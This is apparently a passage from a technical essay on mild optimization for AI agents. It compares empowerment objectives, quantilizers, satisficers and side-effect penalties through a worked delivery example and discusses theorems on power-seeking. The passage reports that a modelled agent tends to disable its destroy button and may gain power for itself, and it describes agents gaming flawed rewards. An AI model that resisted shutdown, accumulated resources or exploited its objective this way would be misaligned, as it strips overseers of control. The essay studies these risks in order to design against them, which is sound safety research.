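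Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the formula from a list of desired properties and add a parameter for aversion to uncertainty. They choose a positive value because they want the agent to reduce uncertainty. At the value that makes the objective easiest to compute, the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of

−2^(−ηP),

where P is people's combined power in each period and η is positive. This is exponential utility with a risk aversion of η ln 2, so it has a precautionary motive. The 2025 paper's experiment used η = 1.1, which makes the risk aversion 0.76. If power could be stored like the units in the two-period stock problem, the earlier formula ασ²/4 would give a reserve of 0.76 bits for a standard deviation of 2 bits. The reserve would serve people's power instead of the agent's own goals, but the agent might still be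 the one holding it.

The agent also has a reason to protect itself, since it can't help anyone if people destroy it. In the 2026 paper's analysis of a simple model, the agent disables its destroy button in most cases. It usually leaves its pause button working, unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or considers its own help too valuable. Heitzig and Potham expect it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example through research that only it can understand.

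The experimental evidence is still slight. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot in a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. The experiment didn't test whether the robot would stockpile anything. The 2026 paper leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. It mentions using the power measure as a constraint, for example by never letting the measure fall below its starting value. This would be closer to the original aspirations, but the paper notes that it might be impossible to satisfy and analyses only soft maximization.

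## Choosing between these designs and quantilization or other mild optimization

The designs so far try to remove the precautionary motive by changing the agent's preferences under uncertainty. A quantilizer keeps the objective, including any precautionary motive in it, and limits how far the agent's behaviour can depart from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a form of mild optimization, a term for designs meant to stop an agent from pursuing its objective to the extreme. According to MIRI, the research institute where she worked, the trusted distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

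### Quantilizing the delivery example

The designer chooses a base distribution over actions and a fraction q. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best-ranked part of the base distribution, up to a total probability of q. It then draws one action at random from that part, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it takes the best action that the base distribution can produce.

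In the delivery example, 10 units are needed and the supply is either 0 or 20. An agent with the cap on realized satisfaction and r reserve units has an expected satisfaction of 5 + r/2. Suppose people doing this job buy no reserve 90% of the time, 5 units 9% of the time and 10 units 1% of the time.

| q | Buys 0 | Buys 5 | Buys 10 | Average reserve | Chance of full delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
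| 1 (the base itself) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.55 | 50.5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 1.1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 5.5 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 6 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 100% |

The agent still has a precautionary motive. If units cost a tiny amount and the supply were certain to be 10, the agent would rank an empty store first, and with q = 0.1 it would never buy anything. All 5.5 units in the third row are therefore precautionary. But the agent buys 10 units only ten times as often as people do, while a maximizer with the same objective always buys 10.

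All three reserves tie under the cap on expected satisfaction, because each already reaches the cap. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows the quantilizer to order tied actions arbitrarily, so an unlucky ordering could still give an average of 5.5 units. If the agent instead breaks ties in proportion to the base distribution, it samples from that distribution unchanged and holds 0.55 units on average.

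### The guarantee

Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the rest by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the objective leaves out and which is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, and this bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. If buying 10 units leaves a hospital short of supplies, at a hidden cost of 1,000, the expected cost is 10 under the base distribution, 100 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1, and 1,000 for the maximizer.

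This limits how often the agent buys a large reserve, but not how large the reserve can be. If people occasionally buy a million units, the quantilizer may do so too, up to ten times as often.

The same limit applies to self-modification. A satisficer can accept becoming a maximizer, but MIRI points out that maximizing isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, and that a base distribution can make delegating to a maximizer very unlikely. If people would build a maximizer in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and their decisions as its base distribution would do so in at most one out of 100,000.

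### When a quantilizer is the best choice

Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the best worst-case guarantee when the designer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is at most k.

In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the action whose probability the design raises most. If the design makes that action t times as likely as in the base distribution, the expected cost is tk, where k is the bound on expected cost under the base distribution. Among designs that raise no action's probability by more than a factor of t, a quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows until the probability runs out. A design that ever takes an action with zero probability in the base distribution has no guarantee, because that action's cost could be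 unlimited without affecting the base average.

The best q maximizes expected utility minus k/q. In the delivery example, the answer depends on k as follows.

| Average hidden cost under the base, k | Best q | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | 0.01 | Always 10 |
| Between 0.025 and 0.275 | 0.1 | 5 or 10 |
| Above 0.275 | 1 | The same as people do |

The total benefit of a full reserve is 5 units of satisfaction, and a hidden cost averaging about a twentieth of that is enough to make copying people the best choice. A designer who knows more about the cost, for example that it rises steadily with the reserve, may be able to do better than any quantilizer.

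### Where the guarantee fails

A quantilizer multiplies any harm in the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human writing and asking it to describe how a good person would do the task. The model might instead imitate someone who wrongly believes they are good, or an AI pretending to be good. The post argues that a smaller q makes this worse, since the agent relies on rarer and less familiar outputs. It also argues that quantilizing probably adds little to a model that people would trust without it.

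The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 1/q samples and use the best. This keeps each action's probability within the same limit but achieves less expected utility. With ten samples in the delivery example, the agent buys nothing 35% of the time, and its average reserve is 3.7 units. Reaching q = 0.001 this way takes a thousand samples per decision.

Rerunning the agent can also remove the safety margin. Suppose 99% of the base distribution does nothing, 0.9% is useful and 0.1% is harmful. An operator who reruns even the unquantilized model until it does something gets a harmful action one time in ten. If the harmful actions also score best, quantilizing over only the useful and harmful actions with q = 0.1 always selects a harmful one.

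The quantilizer can build up reserves even if its objective contains no precautionary motive, because the base distribution may include the reserves that the designer wants to avoid. If people buy 10 units 90% of the time because they worry about shortages, the quantilizer with a cap on expected satisfaction also buys 10 units 90% of the time.

MIRI also reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent faces three deliveries and keeps each reserve, it can either quantilize each purchase separately or rank whole plans by total expected satisfaction and quantilize once.

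| Method, with q = 0.1 | Average total reserve | Chance of holding at least 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.65 | 0.6% |
| Quantilize whole plans once | 7.95 | 6.1% |
| Quantilize each purchase | 16.5 | 100% |

If harm adds up from one purchase to the next, quantilizing each purchase separately keeps the total within ten times the base level. But if harm begins only at 15 units, quantilizing separately makes it more than 160 times as likely. With n separate decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10ⁿ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many-step problems by replacing the general hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward, which generalizes an assumption that costs in different rounds are independent. With this change, it gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.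 A stockpile that becomes dangerous only above some total fits this setup only if each state includes the stock.

The third failure comes from hidden benefits. Suppose that buying nothing has a hidden benefit of 1 and buying 10 units has a hidden cost of 90. Under the base distribution, these choices have probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, so the average hidden cost is 0.01 · 90 − 0.9 · 1 = 0. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 never gets the benefit and incurs the cost one time in ten, so its expected hidden cost is 9, which exceeds ten times the base average of zero.

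Carey shows that if no action's hidden benefit exceeds c, the expected hidden cost is at most k/q + (1 − q)c/q, which is exactly 9 here. Carey also shows that if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If only costs are limited, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or maximizing, depending on the numbers. One-sided costs are plausible for a narrow task where the objective captures most of what is good about an action. For an agent with wide influence, neither limit is easy to defend.

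Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the true score: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop and playing pinball. The robot, for instance, earned reward for leaning forward, which it could do by falling over. Agents trained to maximize the stated reward earned plenty of it but had poor true scores, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks. However, only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation of human players. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball, even though pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These results are modest evidence, from five runs per method, that quantilizing prevents the worst exploitation of a flawed objective, but none of the tasks involved stockpiling.

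### Satisficing and penalties on side effects

With the cap on realized satisfaction and a threshold of 7.5, a satisficer needs at least 5 reserve units. It would need none if the supply were certain to be 10, so satisficing doesn't remove the incentive to hold a reserve. The threshold also sets only a minimum. If the agent can hold from 0 to 100 units and chooses uniformly at random among the acceptable reserves, it holds 52.5 on average. Most of that comes from the random choice, since it would hold 50 on average if the supply were certain.

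The designer can limit this by drawing the acceptable action from a base distribution. With the distribution used above, the satisficer then buys 5 units 90% of the time and 10 units 10% of the time, just like the quantilizer with q = 0.1. The two designs differ when the task gets harder. If the threshold rises to 8, only the 10-unit reserve qualifies, and the satisficer buys it every time, a hundred times as often as people do. A quantilizer would keep this factor fixed and perform worse, whereas a satisficer lets it grow to keep meeting the threshold. Uncertainty about the supply also increases the satisficer's factor. If the supply were certain, every action would qualify and the factor would be 1.

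A side-effect penalty reduces the agent's utility based on how much the agent changes the world, usually compared with doing nothing. If each reserve unit in the delivery example incurs a penalty of λ, the agent maximizes 5 + r/2 − λr. It buys all 10 units if λ is below ½ and none if λ is above ½. The precautionary incentive remains, and the penalty may or may not outweigh it.

The choice of what to penalize matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the penalty counts only units in the agent's own store, the agent can avoid it by paying a supplier to keep 10 units ready. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Alexander Turner discusses attainable utility preservation, a method he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli. The method penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. It would count a contract for 10 units if the units would help with any of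 those goals, no matter who stored them.

A penalty can also create a precautionary motive. If it counts changes in either direction, a side effect that is equally likely to be +4 or −4 incurs the same expected penalty as a guaranteed effect of 4, although its mean is zero. The agent then gains by getting equipment that makes its side effects more predictable, unless getting the equipment adds more penalty than it removes.

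### Whether mild optimizers seek power anyway

Turner has argued that mild optimization leaves a more general incentive to acquire resources. He and Tadepalli make the argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, using the three outcomes from the earlier satisficer example, worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The outcomes come from the video game Pac-Man, where one path leads to death by a ghost and the other to a cherry or an apple. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and in each of these, swapping its utility with either fruit's makes survival best. A maximizer therefore survives under the other four orders.

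Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if swaps like these can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. If n different swaps do this and never lead to the same result, at least n times as many arrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Resources usually keep more outcomes open, so they expect retargetable agents to tend to acquire resources. The rules they cover include maximizing, minimizing, satisficing, making better options more likely without always choosing the best, and quantilizing, but only with a uniform base distribution in the case of quantilizing.

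That condition matters a lot. Suppose the base distribution gives 99% probability to an outcome that needs no extra resources and 0.5% to each of two outcomes that do. The chance that a quantilizer picks one of those two is as follows.

| Rank of the outcome that needs no resources | q = 0.1 | q = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Best (two of six orders) | 0% | 0% |
| Second (two of six orders) | 5% | 100% |
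| Worst (two of six orders) | 10% | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the agent favours the modest outcome under every order, so the tendency disappears. With q = 0.005, it behaves like the maximizer. The argument therefore need not apply to a quantilizer if its base distribution makes acquiring resources rare and q isn't too small.

Turner went further and claimed that no scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency. Heitzig objected that he could find no formal proof of this, and suspected that the argument assumed a uniformly random choice among policies, which his group's aspiration algorithms don't make.

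The 2022 paper does state a theorem of this kind, for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one, not just more options, meaning that relabelling outcomes can turn the smaller set into n different parts of the larger one. The relabelling must also leave the full set of options unchanged.

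The theorem answers Heitzig's request for a formal result, and it doesn't require a uniform choice. But his conclusion about his own method still holds when the agent uses safety criteria. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that treat options with the same expected utility differently, such as one that prefers low variance, one that stays close to a default, or a quantilizer with an unequal base distribution. Even when the theorem doesn't apply, a badly chosen criterion could still favour acquiring resources.

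Removing the precautionary motive doesn't answer Turner's argument. Pac-Man knows exactly where each path leads, so the tendency to survive doesn't depend on uncertainty. The theorem also covers an agent that caps its expected satisfaction and chooses with equal probability among the options that reach the cap, because its choices depend only on expected values.

Quadratic loss is a partial exception. With a target of 10, holdings of 0, 10 and 20 units have losses of 100, 0 and 100. Swapping the last two losses gives 100, 100 and 0, which no quadratic loss can produce, whatever its target or scale. The theorem requires that the agent could have had the swapped objective, so it wouldn't apply directly if the designer could be sure that the agent had some quadratic loss, but training doesn't guarantee that. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that changing the reward changes the goals a trained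 agent ends up with, and that better training methods are easier to redirect. Their example is the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an early deep-learning agent explored too little to leave the first room, whatever the reward.

There is also dispute over how much the counting predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the earlier theorem about optimal agents on which the 2022 paper builds. He argues that an agent maximizes the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do if those values were swapped around. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same counting implies that most agents would choose to enter the network. If that is right, the danger has an easy fix, but if agents would see that all those states are much the same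 as being shut down, counting states was a poor guide in the first place.

Thorstad adds that an agent can value keeping its options open without wanting to disempower anyone. These are good reasons not to read the theorem as a forecast, and Turner and Tadepalli write that it doesn't prove anyone will build such agents. It is more useful as a warning that if a design is safe only because the designer chose the right utilities, there may be many wrong choices that lead the agent to take more.

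### What favours each choice, and what to combine

The two approaches deal with different errors, so a designer can use both. The next table shows the reserve in the delivery example for several objectives, first for an agent that maximizes each one and then for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the same base distribution.

| Objective | Maximizer's reserve | Quantilizer's average reserve |
|---|---|---|
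| Risk neutral, each unit worth more than it costs | As much as it can get | 5.5 |
| Cap on realized satisfaction, cheap units | 10 | 5.5 |
| Cap on expected satisfaction, free units, ties broken by the base | Undetermined | 0.55 |
| Cap on expected satisfaction, small cost outside the cap | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic loss with a target of 10 | 0 | 0 |

Quantilizing helps the risk-neutral agent most, because nothing else stops it from accumulating resources. For an agent with quadratic loss, quantilizing limits purchases of sensors and insurance. If people buy a particular sensor 1% of the time, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of human actions buys it at most 10% of the time.

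Combining the cap on expected satisfaction with quantilization adds protection against extreme gambles. For example, an agent told to use the fewest resources may choose a 1% chance of delivering 1,000 units because it uses slightly fewer resources. If people take that gamble one time in a thousand, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in a hundred. This combination is probably the best choice for a single task where a failed delivery is tolerable and we have a reliable record of how people do it.

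Without such a record, a quantilizer is of little use. Limiting purchases through an aspiration or a penalty makes more sense, provided the designer can list and measure the resources that matter. A designer who isn't sure of the list can include the penalty in the objective and quantilize the result, which limits how far the agent can exploit anything the penalty misses. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions, the designer should quantilize whole plans or set q close to 1, because the 1/q factors multiply across decisions.

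A strict delivery requirement is harder to combine with a quantilizer. In the delivery example, a 90% chance of success requires buying 10 units 80% of the time, which is 80 times as often as people do. That takes a q of 0.0125 or less, and the guarantee then allows up to 80 times the hidden cost of the base distribution. If delivery matters that much, it would be safer for people to choose the reserve in advance and include it in the agent's target.
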